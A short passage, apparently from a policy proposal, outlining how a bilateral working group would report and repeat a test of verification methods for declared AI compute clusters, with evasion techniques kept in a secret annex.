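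In the sixth month, the group would write a short main report that all its members accepted and put disagreements in national annexes. The chair would send it to both governments on the same day. The published version would include the detection rates, false alarms and leaks, with their uncertainties. Successful evasion methods would go into a secret annex because, as Scher warns, research on verification could also help evaders.

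The results would apply only to declared clusters, not hidden data centres, and only to the tricks these engineers thought of. The group would then repeat the test on newer chips, with a different team of evaders who had read the secret annex.
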